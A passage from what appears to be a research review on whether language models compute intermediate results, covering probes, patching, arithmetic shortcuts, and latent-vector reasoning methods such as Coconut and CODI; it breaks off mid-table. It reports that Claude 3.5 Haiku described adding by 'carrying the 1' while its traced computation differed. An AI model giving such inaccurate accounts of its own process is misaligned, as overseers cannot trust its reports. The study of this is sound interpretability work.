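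The 8% is unresolved. It is reliably above zero but below the 10% threshold that Shalev Merin had set for saying that the positions carry something. Most of it comes from the equals sign just before the answer, which alone gave 5.8% and 5.4%, though this breakdown was not part of the original plan. Something at the equals sign helps determine the answer, and it could be an early form of the answer or copies of the digits. If the equals sign counts as the start of the model's output, this result also fits the original conclusion.

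These results don't show whether b ever forms as a separate step. The model could combine all three digits at once near the end, or recall a memorized answer, since there are few possible problems. (The next section covers such learned shortcuts.) The retest also covers only one of the nine original models and one of the five levels, and only problems with small digits that the model answered correctly. Nor do the results show that intermediates generally form late in models, since in the test with cities, the country was available at the city's token from layer 4 in the same model.

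Shalev Merin also checked the suggestion that failed problems lack the intermediate. Among problems with the same operations, the probe's score for b was 0.04 lower when the model failed, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all problems, the score was higher on wrongly answered problems (0.77) than on correctly answered ones (0.73), but most of the wrong answers came from problems with two subtractions, where b was easiest to read.

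### A looped model that might hold a running total

Ouro-1.4B is a small looped model that makes up to four passes through its layers. One hope is that the extra passes work as a hidden chain of thought. When the model answers school maths problems directly, its accuracy rises from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four, but almost all of the gain comes with the second pass, which also improves its scores on benchmarks without any arithmetic. These scores don't show whether the loops compute intermediate values, so Shalev Merin examined the model's internal states.

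The problems were the sticker stories (30 + 30 − 13 in Maya's case). At the token for the tens digit of the answer, just before the model writes the last digit, the unwritten first step passed the tests for copies, operation and mixing. The ratio of 0.63 comes from this position. The tens digit contains some information about carrying and borrowing. When the analysis accounted for that, the ratio was 0.57, against a threshold of 0.25 recalculated for this design.

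So something in the state varies with the operation that the first step requires. The signal is faint, at under 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11% to 15% where a model is about to write a value. The state may instead hold the answer with the last number added back, as described earlier. No label can distinguish that from a computed first step, because the two are always the same number.

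A running total should be present before the model reads the 13, but Shalev Merin found no clear sign of one at the end of the sentence about the second 30. Replacing the token of the number itself changed the answer in 91% of pairs, while replacing all the states in the rest of that sentence changed it in only 0.1%. As in Qwen, the model goes back to the number when the calculation requires it.

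It is unclear whether Ouro-1.4B uses the faint signal. Clamping the signal changed the last digit to the predicted one in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% when clamping random directions and 91% when clamping the answer's own directions. Under the planned rule, the signal counts as unused, but that rule relied on a comparison that later proved weak, and Shalev Merin treats the question as unresolved.

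### Readable intermediates in other arithmetic

Two other studies from 2026 reach similar conclusions with different methods. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines two-digit addition and multiplication in three open models. It starts from the premise that every intermediate result in a written calculation depends on the same few digits. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for one of these quantities can succeed by detecting the other.

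The researchers tried to decode 108 such quantities at five layers of each model and succeeded for 89% of the combinations. They then tested whether the values of a quantity form a recognisable geometric shape, such as a helix, and whether disturbing that shape changes the output. They also tested whether the evidence for the shape grows when they remove the directions of related quantities, which would suggest that the shape belongs to this quantity. Of the 1,330 cases in which they could judge whether a shape belonged to its quantity, 46 met all the criteria.

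That is not an estimate of how often models compute their intermediates, because the thresholds are strict and a quantity that another one fully determines, like the last digit of the answer, is expected to fail the middle question whatever the model does. The comparison between cases is more useful. Disturbing a shape affected the output in 41% of the cases where the shape belonged to the quantity and 42% of those where it did not. So even good evidence that a value has its own representation does little to show whether the model uses it.

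Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers from scratch to find one digit of a number in a given base. To get the tens digit of 255 in base 10, for example, a person divides 255 by 10, drops the fraction to get the quotient, 25, and takes the remainder after dividing 25 by 10, which is 5. The models got 99.83% of new problems right. At the token that specifies which digit to find, linear probes predicted the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

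Part of that success did not come from training, since the probes could already recover much of the quotient from networks with random weights. As with the synthetic mixtures above, a probe can recover a function of the inputs from a network that merely scrambles them.

They then replaced what the answer positions receive from that token with the equivalent from another problem. When the other problem had a different number or base, the answer never changed. When it had a different digit position, the answer changed to the other problem's in 99.84% of cases. A quotient depends on all three inputs, so if the answer positions were receiving the quotient, changing the number or base should also have changed the answer. The answer positions take only the digit position from that token. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine their inputs, so a quotient may still form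 there, even though the standard method of solving the problem gives no reason to look there.

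## Arithmetic solved without the expected running total

The method taught in schools is only one way to add numbers. Language models can get ordinary sums right without the running total or carried digit that a person would use.

### Keeping a total or chaining the numbers

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on lists of equations such as m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, b = ?. Every step after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 23 counts as 0 and 24 as 1. The training problems had up to five steps. Lin and colleagues dropped test problems that extended a training problem, because the model might have memorised the earlier results.

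In the first experiment, the equations were always listed in the order of calculation. The model solved every problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven.

To see how, the researchers patched in states from altered problems. In the original problem, a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. One kind of altered problem, such as a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, changes the numbers but keeps d at 15. The other kind, such as a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, changes d to 9 and serves as the positive control. From the third step on, states from the first kind had little effect on the answer, while states from the second had a clear effect. So by then the model was relying on the value of d and not on the numbers used to compute it.

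They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes up six tokens, and with a window of six the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once the window was larger. This is consistent with the model passing a running total from step to step, but it could also pass copied numbers this way, so the patching is better evidence.

In the second experiment, the training data listed the equations in varying orders. The new model got only about 40% of five-step problems right. Its accuracy was at least 90% when no equation subtracted a variable from a number, 9% to 20% when one did, and 5% or less when two or more did. Guessing among 23 values would give about 4%.

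Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the model ignores the variables and chains the numbers together with their signs. The table's second row differs from the first only in the order of the subtraction.

| Second equation | Keeping a total | Chaining the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| z = m − 11 | m = 11, z = 0, b = 22 | 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22 |
| z = 11 − m | m = 11, z = 0, b = 22 | 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44 |

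The routes differ at the second equation. In 11 − m, the minus sign applies to all of m, so the 16 should become −16 and the −5 should become +5. Chaining leaves both signs unchanged and gives 44, or 21 after wrapping around.

A model that chains numbers may still form the expected totals. In the first row, adding from left to right gives 11 and then 0, the values of m and z. With the equations in reverse order, the chain is 22 − 11 + 16 − 5, with partial totals of 11 and 27. The answer is still 22, but z = 0 never occurs, so a probe for z could find nothing even though the model answers correctly.

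Patching supports the explanation. Lin and colleagues patched a larger GPT-2, which started from pretrained weights, on three-step problems where they changed the first number. When no variable was subtracted, only states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer, whatever the order of the equations. When variables were subtracted, a state at a variable's token also affected the answer. They conclude that the model needs the variable's value there, though that state could also hold a copy of the first number.

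The failure becomes much milder with better models and more data. These are accuracies on five-step problems in random order, after training on varying orders:

| Model | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer GPT-2, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 24-layer GPT-2, pretrained | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, with ten times as many five-step patterns as in its second-largest training set | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
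| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

Lin and colleagues correctly say that the larger models still have the problem. But a model that only chained numbers would score about 4% in every column after the first, so the larger models must have some way of handling subtracted variables that becomes less reliable as the number of those variables grows.

The researchers also gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024, with instructions to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variables to about 30% on problems with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. Lin and colleagues infer that these models probably use shortcuts as well, but nobody examined the models' internal computations, and the results don't entirely fit chaining. On a version written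 in words, with two subtracted variables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 35% when the steps were in the order of calculation and 5% when they were in reverse, whereas chaining should fail about equally in both orders.

### Two paths to 95

Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The obvious intermediates are the 15 and the carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, the method they used for the Dallas question. They found two parallel paths that don't match these steps.

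The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The approximate sum already accounts for the carry, so there is no separate step for it.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones and "carried the 1". The researchers traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. So a model's explanation that agrees with the answer key isn't independent support for the key, because both may come from the textbook method.

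A probe for the carry might also agree. As with Maya's stickers, it could calculate the carry backwards from the answer and copies of the inputs. The carry is 1 whenever the answer's tens digit is larger than the sum of the inputs' tens digits, as 9 is larger than 3 + 5.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit path on a list of academic references. The model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. The feature for 6 and 9 was active again. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses this feature to choose the last digit.

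The same model does seem to form an expected intermediate on other problems. For (4 + 5) × 3, the graph contains features for 4 + 5 that push towards the answer 9, but also features that recognise a further step and use the 9 to reach 27. This is a graph of one prompt, so it is only suggestive. (The section on the Jacobian lens describes arithmetic values that appear in order in Claude Opus 4.5.)

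### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar patchwork at a finer scale in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They patched individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, while Llama 3 8B completed prompts like "226 − 68 =". In the upper half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. Each raises the score of 158 a little or helps later neurons do so, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

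They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. Switching off one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit its pattern, and by less on other problems. This account includes no borrowing step, which a person would use to solve 226 − 68. But the researchers chose the types by looking for patterns that people recognise, so they could have missed a neuron that tracks borrowing or given it another label.

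Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order in the same model. They looked for neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds digits, then swapped the activations of one group at a time between sums. For example, when they gave the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. These swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

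They also tried a swap that should cause a carry, using the units neurons from 347 + 415. If those neurons also handled the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The swap mainly favoured 572 instead, so the carry seems to be handled elsewhere. This is not very surprising, because they had selected the neurons using only sums without carries.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the narrow rules may be fragments of these digit groups. A neuron for even results would belong with the units, and one for results between 900 and 999 with the hundreds. They looked at only a small sample of neurons, but the idea is plausible. It also means that a model can have two different lists of intermediates for the same sum, one of ranges and remainders and the other of separate digits, and that neither list includes the carried 1.

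In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the rules are specific to one way of writing a problem. They compared symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models and found a set of important neurons common to all three formats. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the correct run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons fixed almost none.

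The finding shows that the formats share the last part of the process. It is weaker evidence about how the model adds, because the donor run contains the right answer to the same sum and many of the copied neurons promote particular answers, so copying them may simply transfer the answer. For addition in the largest model, labels that describe the answer, such as its range or digit pattern, were far more common among the shared neurons than labels that describe the inputs.

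### The right digit behind a wrong answer

In the cases so far, the models were right without the expected step. In other cases, the correct value can be decoded from a model that is about to write a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied additions of three-digit numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained two sets of probes on the model's state at the equals sign, one to predict the hundreds digit the model would write and the other to predict the correct hundreds digit.

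The model makes few mistakes on such sums, 3,329 in 319,972, and all but one affect the hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues therefore built a set of 800 problems balanced between right and wrong answers. In the deepest layers, the best probes predicted the digit the model gave about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90%.

The second figure covers right and wrong answers together. If the model got half the test problems wrong and the probe was perfect on the rest, 90% overall would still require about 80% on the errors. A probe that only read off the model's answer would get about 50% overall. So the correct digit is decodable in most of the error cases, though the exact share is unknown. The evidence is weaker when the model reasons in free-form text. The best probe there got 69% for the correct digit, so by the same calculation it could have been right on as few as 38% of the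 errors.

The probe might be adding the numbers itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of both inputs at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy. The correct answer became readable only in much later layers, so they argue that the answer probes are not just adding the inputs. But later layers may hold the digits in a form that is easier to combine, and the probes had only about 560 training examples from which to learn addition.

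The hundreds digit is also a poor choice for this test. For sums below 1,000, it rises with the size of the sum, so a probe can estimate it from copied digits, which is the problem raised in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. The last digit would have been a harder test.

Sun and colleagues think the states probably contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines and the model fails to decode fully. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how this could work. For 327 + 371 = 698, a rough estimate of "near 700" doesn't settle whether the first digit is 6 or 7. A model could output 7 while its state still contained enough information about the other digits for a probe to predict 6. In that case, the state would never have held 698 as a finished result.

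This matters when researchers use an answer key to find where a model went wrong, because a probe that matches the key shows that the correct value is present but not that the model used it. Suppose a model is given a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3 and answers 7. If a probe decodes b as 5, the model may have completed the first step correctly and failed at the second. But another probe, trained on what the model goes on to write for b, might decode 6 from the same state, which would explain the 7.

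In a further experiment, a probe flagged 178 wrong steps in written solutions, and the researchers prompted the model to redo each one. At best, it corrected 11.8% of them. One might expect a higher rate if the correct values were present in a form the model could easily use.

### Designs that expose a shortcut

Changing the order of the equations tests whether a model depends on each result coming just before it is needed. Lin and colleagues' first model formed the expected totals, but the variable it needed was always the previous one, so it never had to keep track of variable names. Its totals therefore don't show that it could find the right equation in a shuffled list. Steady accuracy across orders doesn't by itself show that a model forms the expected totals either. When no variables were subtracted, the second model did about equally well in every order, but chaining would give the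 same result because numbers can be added in any order.

Problems longer than any in training rule out memorised answers to whole problems. They don't separate keeping a total from chaining, since both extend to longer lists. GPT-4o's results on nine-step problems show how far a model may get without subtracted variables. A model may also change its method with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a curve to accuracy on additions of increasing length, assuming that a model uses one method throughout. The curve did not fit the results for Google's Gemini Pro until the prompt made the model write out a digit-by-digit procedure. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may use different methods for different lengths without that prompt. If so, no single answer key would suit every length.

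Presenting arithmetic problems in an unusual form can reveal that a model depends on familiar patterns. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes earlier findings that models good at standard addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Such failures show that a model hasn't learned a general rule, but they don't show which steps it takes when it succeeds.

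Mistakes are more informative when a shortcut predicts a particular wrong answer. A model that chains the numbers in m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22 should answer 21. Counting how often wrong answers match such predictions would test Lin and colleagues' explanation more directly than measuring accuracy would. But mistakes may be atypical. Gemma gets about 99% of its sums right, and its errors may come from conditions that rarely arise when it answers correctly.

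Subtracting a variable detects simple chaining, but a model can pass this test without forming a running total if it flips the signs of the earlier numbers, as in 11 − 16 + 5 + 22 = 22. This works for any chain of additions and subtractions, and it also works with multiplication, since (4 + 5) × 3 equals 4 × 3 + 5 × 3.

A stricter test follows the sum with a step that can't be applied to each number separately, such as looking up an element by its atomic number. Greenblatt's question does this by asking for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). A model that answers it must have information that singles out 82, but "near 80" and "ends in 2" together would be enough.

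## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

In the experiments described so far, any latent reasoning had to happen while the model read the question or produced the answer. Some models get extra positions for reasoning, as they would with a chain of thought, but fill them with vectors instead of words. (Looped models such as Ouro repeat their layers without adding positions.) The two most studied methods, Coconut and CODI, both start from an ordinary language model and a set of problems with written solutions.

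### How vectors replace written steps

A model that writes a chain of thought turns its top hidden state into a word, then turns that word back into a vector to use as its next input. This discards most of what the hidden state contained. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which instead feeds the top hidden state directly back in as the next input. A special marker starts this phase and another ends it, after which the model writes words again.

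In training, the model first learns to write full solutions. The researchers then delete the first written step and put vectors in its place, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. For GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, they ended up with six vectors. The training objective penalises errors only in the remaining text, so it sets no target for the vectors. A vector is useful if it makes the rest of the solution easier to predict. With GPT-2, Coconut got 34.1% of GSM8k problems right, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly and 42.9% for one trained to write its steps.

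CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, has no stages. One model learns two tasks together. As the "teacher" it writes out the solution, and as the "student" it goes through six vectors and then answers. Training pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", by minimising

L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ · (1/M) Σ |h(teacher) − h(student)|

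The first two terms penalise errors in the text of each task. The third averages the distance between the two hidden states over the M layers, and training adjusts only the student's states to reduce it. The Greek letters are weights. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the written solutions. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its state at the colon would contain little about the reasoning. On GSM8k, CODI scored 43.7% with GPT-2, against 44.1% for written steps, and 55.6% with Llama 3.2 1B, against 61.6%.

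These vectors are hard to interpret because they contain no text and need not correspond to any word. Deleting a vector may show that the model needs it, but not what it contains. With an arithmetic problem, researchers can at least search the vectors for a short list of numbers, the intermediate results. This answer key is less independent than the ones in earlier sections, though, because both methods train on written solutions that contain the same steps. A model that learned to use vectors without such solutions might store something quite different in them.

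### Two intermediate values in six vectors

In December 2025, interpretability researchers looked for known intermediate results in a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. They filled 20 templates for three-step problems with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more. The expected steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

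The logit lens gave 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values had high probability at these positions, even when the model's final answer was wrong. Most of the other vectors gave nothing readable. The final answer didn't appear in any of them, as one would expect from a model trained on solutions without their last step.

The team then used patching to test whether the model relied on these values. They overwrote one vector at a time with an average of the vectors from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector lowered accuracy noticeably when those problems had different intermediate values, but not when the values were the same. At the other positions, neither kind of average made any difference, and even random vectors did no harm at the sixth and seventh. (Six passes give seven vectors, counting the state at the opening marker.)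 The vectors where patching had no effect may hold something that all such problems share, or nothing that the model needs.

A drop in accuracy can come from disruption alone, so the researchers also checked for a specific wrong answer. If the fifth vector in the example above is replaced with the average for 12 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 12 = 20. Across problems, these predicted answers were much more common than after a random replacement, though still not frequent. The researchers had changed only one vector, and the question still supported the original answer.

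Averaging also helps with the problem of copied digits. A model can reach 16 from 8 × 2 or 4 × 4, so averaging over such problems blurs the inputs but keeps the result. However, the first patching test used only ten combinations of numbers, so problems with the same intermediate results may often have had the same inputs too.

In a last test, the team removed the numbers in the question by averaging, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same two intermediate values worked equally well, while vectors with different values did not help. So the two values are enough for some of the answers, but the model also uses much information directly from the question.

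### Whether the models need their vectors

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k and on two logic tasks with made-up categories, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. A ProsQA question lists facts such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", then asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus.

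They first cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early and recorded how much reasoning a model needed before its answer stopped changing.

| Base model | Form of reasoning | GSM8k | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Written steps | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written steps | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
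| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic tasks, the models had almost always reached their answer before the first vector. Replacing every vector with the average for its position confirmed this, changing accuracy on these tasks by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for the Llama version of Coconut and by 25 to 31.5 points for the other three models.

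Why, then, do models with vectors score so much higher than models trained to answer directly? Models trained to answer directly never see the written solutions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the vectors with the effect of the training data. Dilgren and Wiegreffe separated the two by training models that could answer directly, through vectors or in written steps, depending on a marker. On ProsQA, answering through vectors was never more than 0.4 points away from answering directly. These are the GSM8k scores:

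| Model | Direct answer | Vectors | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

Only the GPT-2 version of CODI gained much from its vectors. The December 2025 team that devised this comparison had found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, from 36.7% to 41.6%. Most of the 24.7-point gap between Shen and colleagues' separately trained models therefore probably came from training on written solutions.

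These scores seem to conflict with the large losses on GSM8k when the researchers averaged the vectors, but those losses occurred in models that had learned to answer only after written steps or vectors. A model that is also trained to answer directly can do nearly as well without the vectors. Whether a model needs them therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on how hard the task is. The comparison is also imperfect, because learning three modes at once lowered Coconut's own score with GPT-2 from 33.1% to 22.1%.

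### Recovering the reference steps

Since the vectors matter only on GSM8k, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reference solutions only there. They applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. They then searched backwards from the answer, checking that each number in the reference solution appeared in one of these lists and that the inputs to each step came before its result.

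In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 3 and 10 appear at the first vector, 30 at the second, 5 and 8 at the fourth, and 40 at the fifth.

This model's lists contained the complete original reference solution for 54% of the problems it got right. This rose to 65% when the search accepted other known solutions, and to 93% when the search could also take input numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under the most lenient rule, but only 8% to 17% when the inputs also had to appear in the lists, because those models mostly store results.

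The lenient rule requires little on short problems. For a two-step problem, only one intermediate number has to appear in the top ten for some vector. Coconut on GPT-2 passed 99% of the time with two steps and 38% with five, while CODI on GPT-2 fell from 85% to 20%. Either longer solutions are harder for the models to hold in six vectors, or the models solve long problems in other ways.

As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to unrelated problems of the same length. Even with five attempts per problem, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists are not broad enough to match just any solution. But these solutions are easy to reject because they usually involve different numbers and a different answer. A harder control would use wrong steps that start from the same numbers and end at the same answer.

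The search also found reference solutions in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the question is how much she had at first. The right steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently by adding the 40 instead of subtracting it. But 60 was sixth in the list at the answer position, so the search counted the correct solution as present.

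### Finding steps without a reference

A reference solution is little help when a model goes wrong, and questions outside test sets usually don't have one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method that starts from the readouts. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each vector, lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced it, and tests each candidate by changing a number in the question.

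In one word problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. In the Llama version of CODI, the third vector reads as 17. Two calculations could give this number, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. If Izzy's 5 is changed to a 6, the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18. The reading changed to 16. The first calculation passed all three checks of this kind, and the second passed only one.

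The researchers applied this method to 460 problems in which every number was distinct and fit in a single token. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could build a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure deserves the most weight, since 5 + 22 − 10 would have passed under the one-check rule. The Llama version scored up to 49 percentage points lower than the GPT-2 version. The method found complete solutions up to 62 percentage points less often for the GPT-2 version's wrong answers than for its correct ones, so it might help flag doubtful answers.

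This is decent evidence that the model computes the value. The logit lens has no trained weights that could do the subtraction itself, and copied digits would not easily explain why the reading changes from 17 to 16 when the 5 becomes a 6. The result is not evidence that the model uses the value, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim it is.

### One reference solution among several

A search for the reference steps can also fail because the model solved the problem correctly in another way. In one GSM8k problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference steps are 40 − 4 = 36, 36 + 40 = 76, 36 + 10 = 46, and 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's vectors contained 36 and 46 but no 76, so the model seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 together at the end. The collection of alternative solutions didn't include this one because its creators had kept the number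 of steps fixed.

The recruitment problem has another solution. If each of the 8 members recruits 2 people, each member accounts for 3 people, and 8 × 3 is 24. A model that worked this way would never compute the 16. CODI probably computed it because of the solutions it trained on, more than because of anything about the problem.

Some steps can also change places. Nothing in Carmen's problem requires the crosswords to come before the sudokus, so a model could have 40 at an early vector and 30 at a later one, or work out both at once. A score that expects the second vector to match the second reference step would mark this as a failure. (The section on small networks takes up the general point that one task can have many correct algorithms.)

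Some evidence suggests that influence between vectors does not follow the order of a written solution. Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) altered one step at a time in models with up to 4 billion parameters and measured how this changed what they could decode at later steps. In written chains of thought on GSM8k, each step mainly influenced the next one. In Coconut and CODI, the strongest influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early vector to the last.

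### ProsQA and the search for several paths at once

The boldest claim about these vectors is that they let a model consider several lines of reasoning at once, which it cannot do with a written word. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to test this. Its facts form a network of about 23 names and categories joined by 36 links. Each question offers two categories, and the right answer is the one that can be reached by following links from a name such as Tom, usually in three to six steps. A model that writes its steps must pick one link at a time and may run into a dead end. Breadth-first search instead follows all the links from Tom, then all the links from the categories they lead to, and so on until it reaches one of the two options.

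On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0% and the model that wrote out its steps scored 77.5%. To see what the vectors contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after one or two of them, made it continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In their example, Alex belongs to four categories. After one vector, "lempus" was the most likely, with a probability of 0.33. After two, "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four, had a probability of 0.87. Hao and colleagues infer that the model had kept several possible paths and later dropped the wrong ones.

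That pattern, a probability of 0.33 for one category and smaller ones for the rest, would also appear in a model that was uncertain about its next word but was not exploring the branches. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that Coconut's training includes many texts that switch from vectors to words, so it is not surprising that the model continues sensibly after an interruption. If the researchers had asked for the answer instead, the model would probably have given it without any vectors.

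In Hao and colleagues' own results, too, the gradual removal of written steps accounts for nearly all of the improvement. They trained a version of Coconut through the same stages but with fixed pause tokens in place of the vectors, so that no hidden state was fed back in, and it scored 96.6%. A version with nothing in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5%. iCoT, an earlier method that also removes the steps gradually without replacing them, scored 98.2%.

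The task may also be easier than it looks. Each question offers two options and only one is reachable, so guessing gives 50%, and a model trained only on final answers, without the intermediate steps, gets 76.7%. The program that generates the networks often stops a new category from descending from both starting points, which sorts many of the categories into two families. Hao and colleagues balanced the families to prevent shortcuts, but a model might still learn to tell which option is in Tom's family without tracing a path. A model could also work backwards from the options, like the small tree-search network described at the start. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a definite shortcut in PrOntoQA. They could solve every question by always moving to the category with the most outgoing links, and a model can estimate the number of links by counting how often each name appears.

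Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, examined what the vectors encode at each step. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated the readout before the first vector and remained dominant afterward. In the model that wrote its steps, the correct next category dominated until the last step, as expected in step-by-step reasoning. Removing the vectors lowered scores by at most 1.0 point in four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the models find the answer in a single pass and then copy it through the remaining steps.

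Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without. At intermediate steps, its vectors gave most weight to the correct next category but still gave substantial weight to its neighbours. This is the best evidence for parallel search, though the 13.8% makes the vectors look more important than they are. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model must often have named something else. This is plausible because it had been trained to name an intermediate category after a small number of vectors. Deeper and narrower models of the same overall size depended much less on their vectors. A 12-layer model scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without.

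### Readable patterns and causal influence

In June 2026, Aswal and colleagues found readable patterns even in comparison models that lacked the supposed mechanism. They tested both well-known patterns: the search-like one on ProsQA and the intermediate numbers on GSM8k.

On ProsQA, they repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement on a version that uses pause tokens instead of feeding vectors back. The probability of categories on the way to the answer rose from the first position to the second, just as in Coconut. In a second comparison model, which fed its vectors back but sometimes jumped between stages in training, that probability was high early on and lower later. So the search-like pattern does not require feeding vectors back, and it seems to depend a good deal on the training schedule.

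On GSM8k, the pause-token model's readouts matched reference steps more often than CODI's did, although the pause-token model solved far fewer problems. A model trained on ordinary written steps also showed a weaker form of CODI's alternation between readable and unreadable positions. But pause tokens have hidden states of their own, and the pause-token model may do real arithmetic in them. Its comparison with CODI is evidence against the idea that intermediate values require feedback, but it doesn't show that the values are irrelevant.

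They then removed the vectors or pause tokens at test time. All four models are based on GPT-2.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
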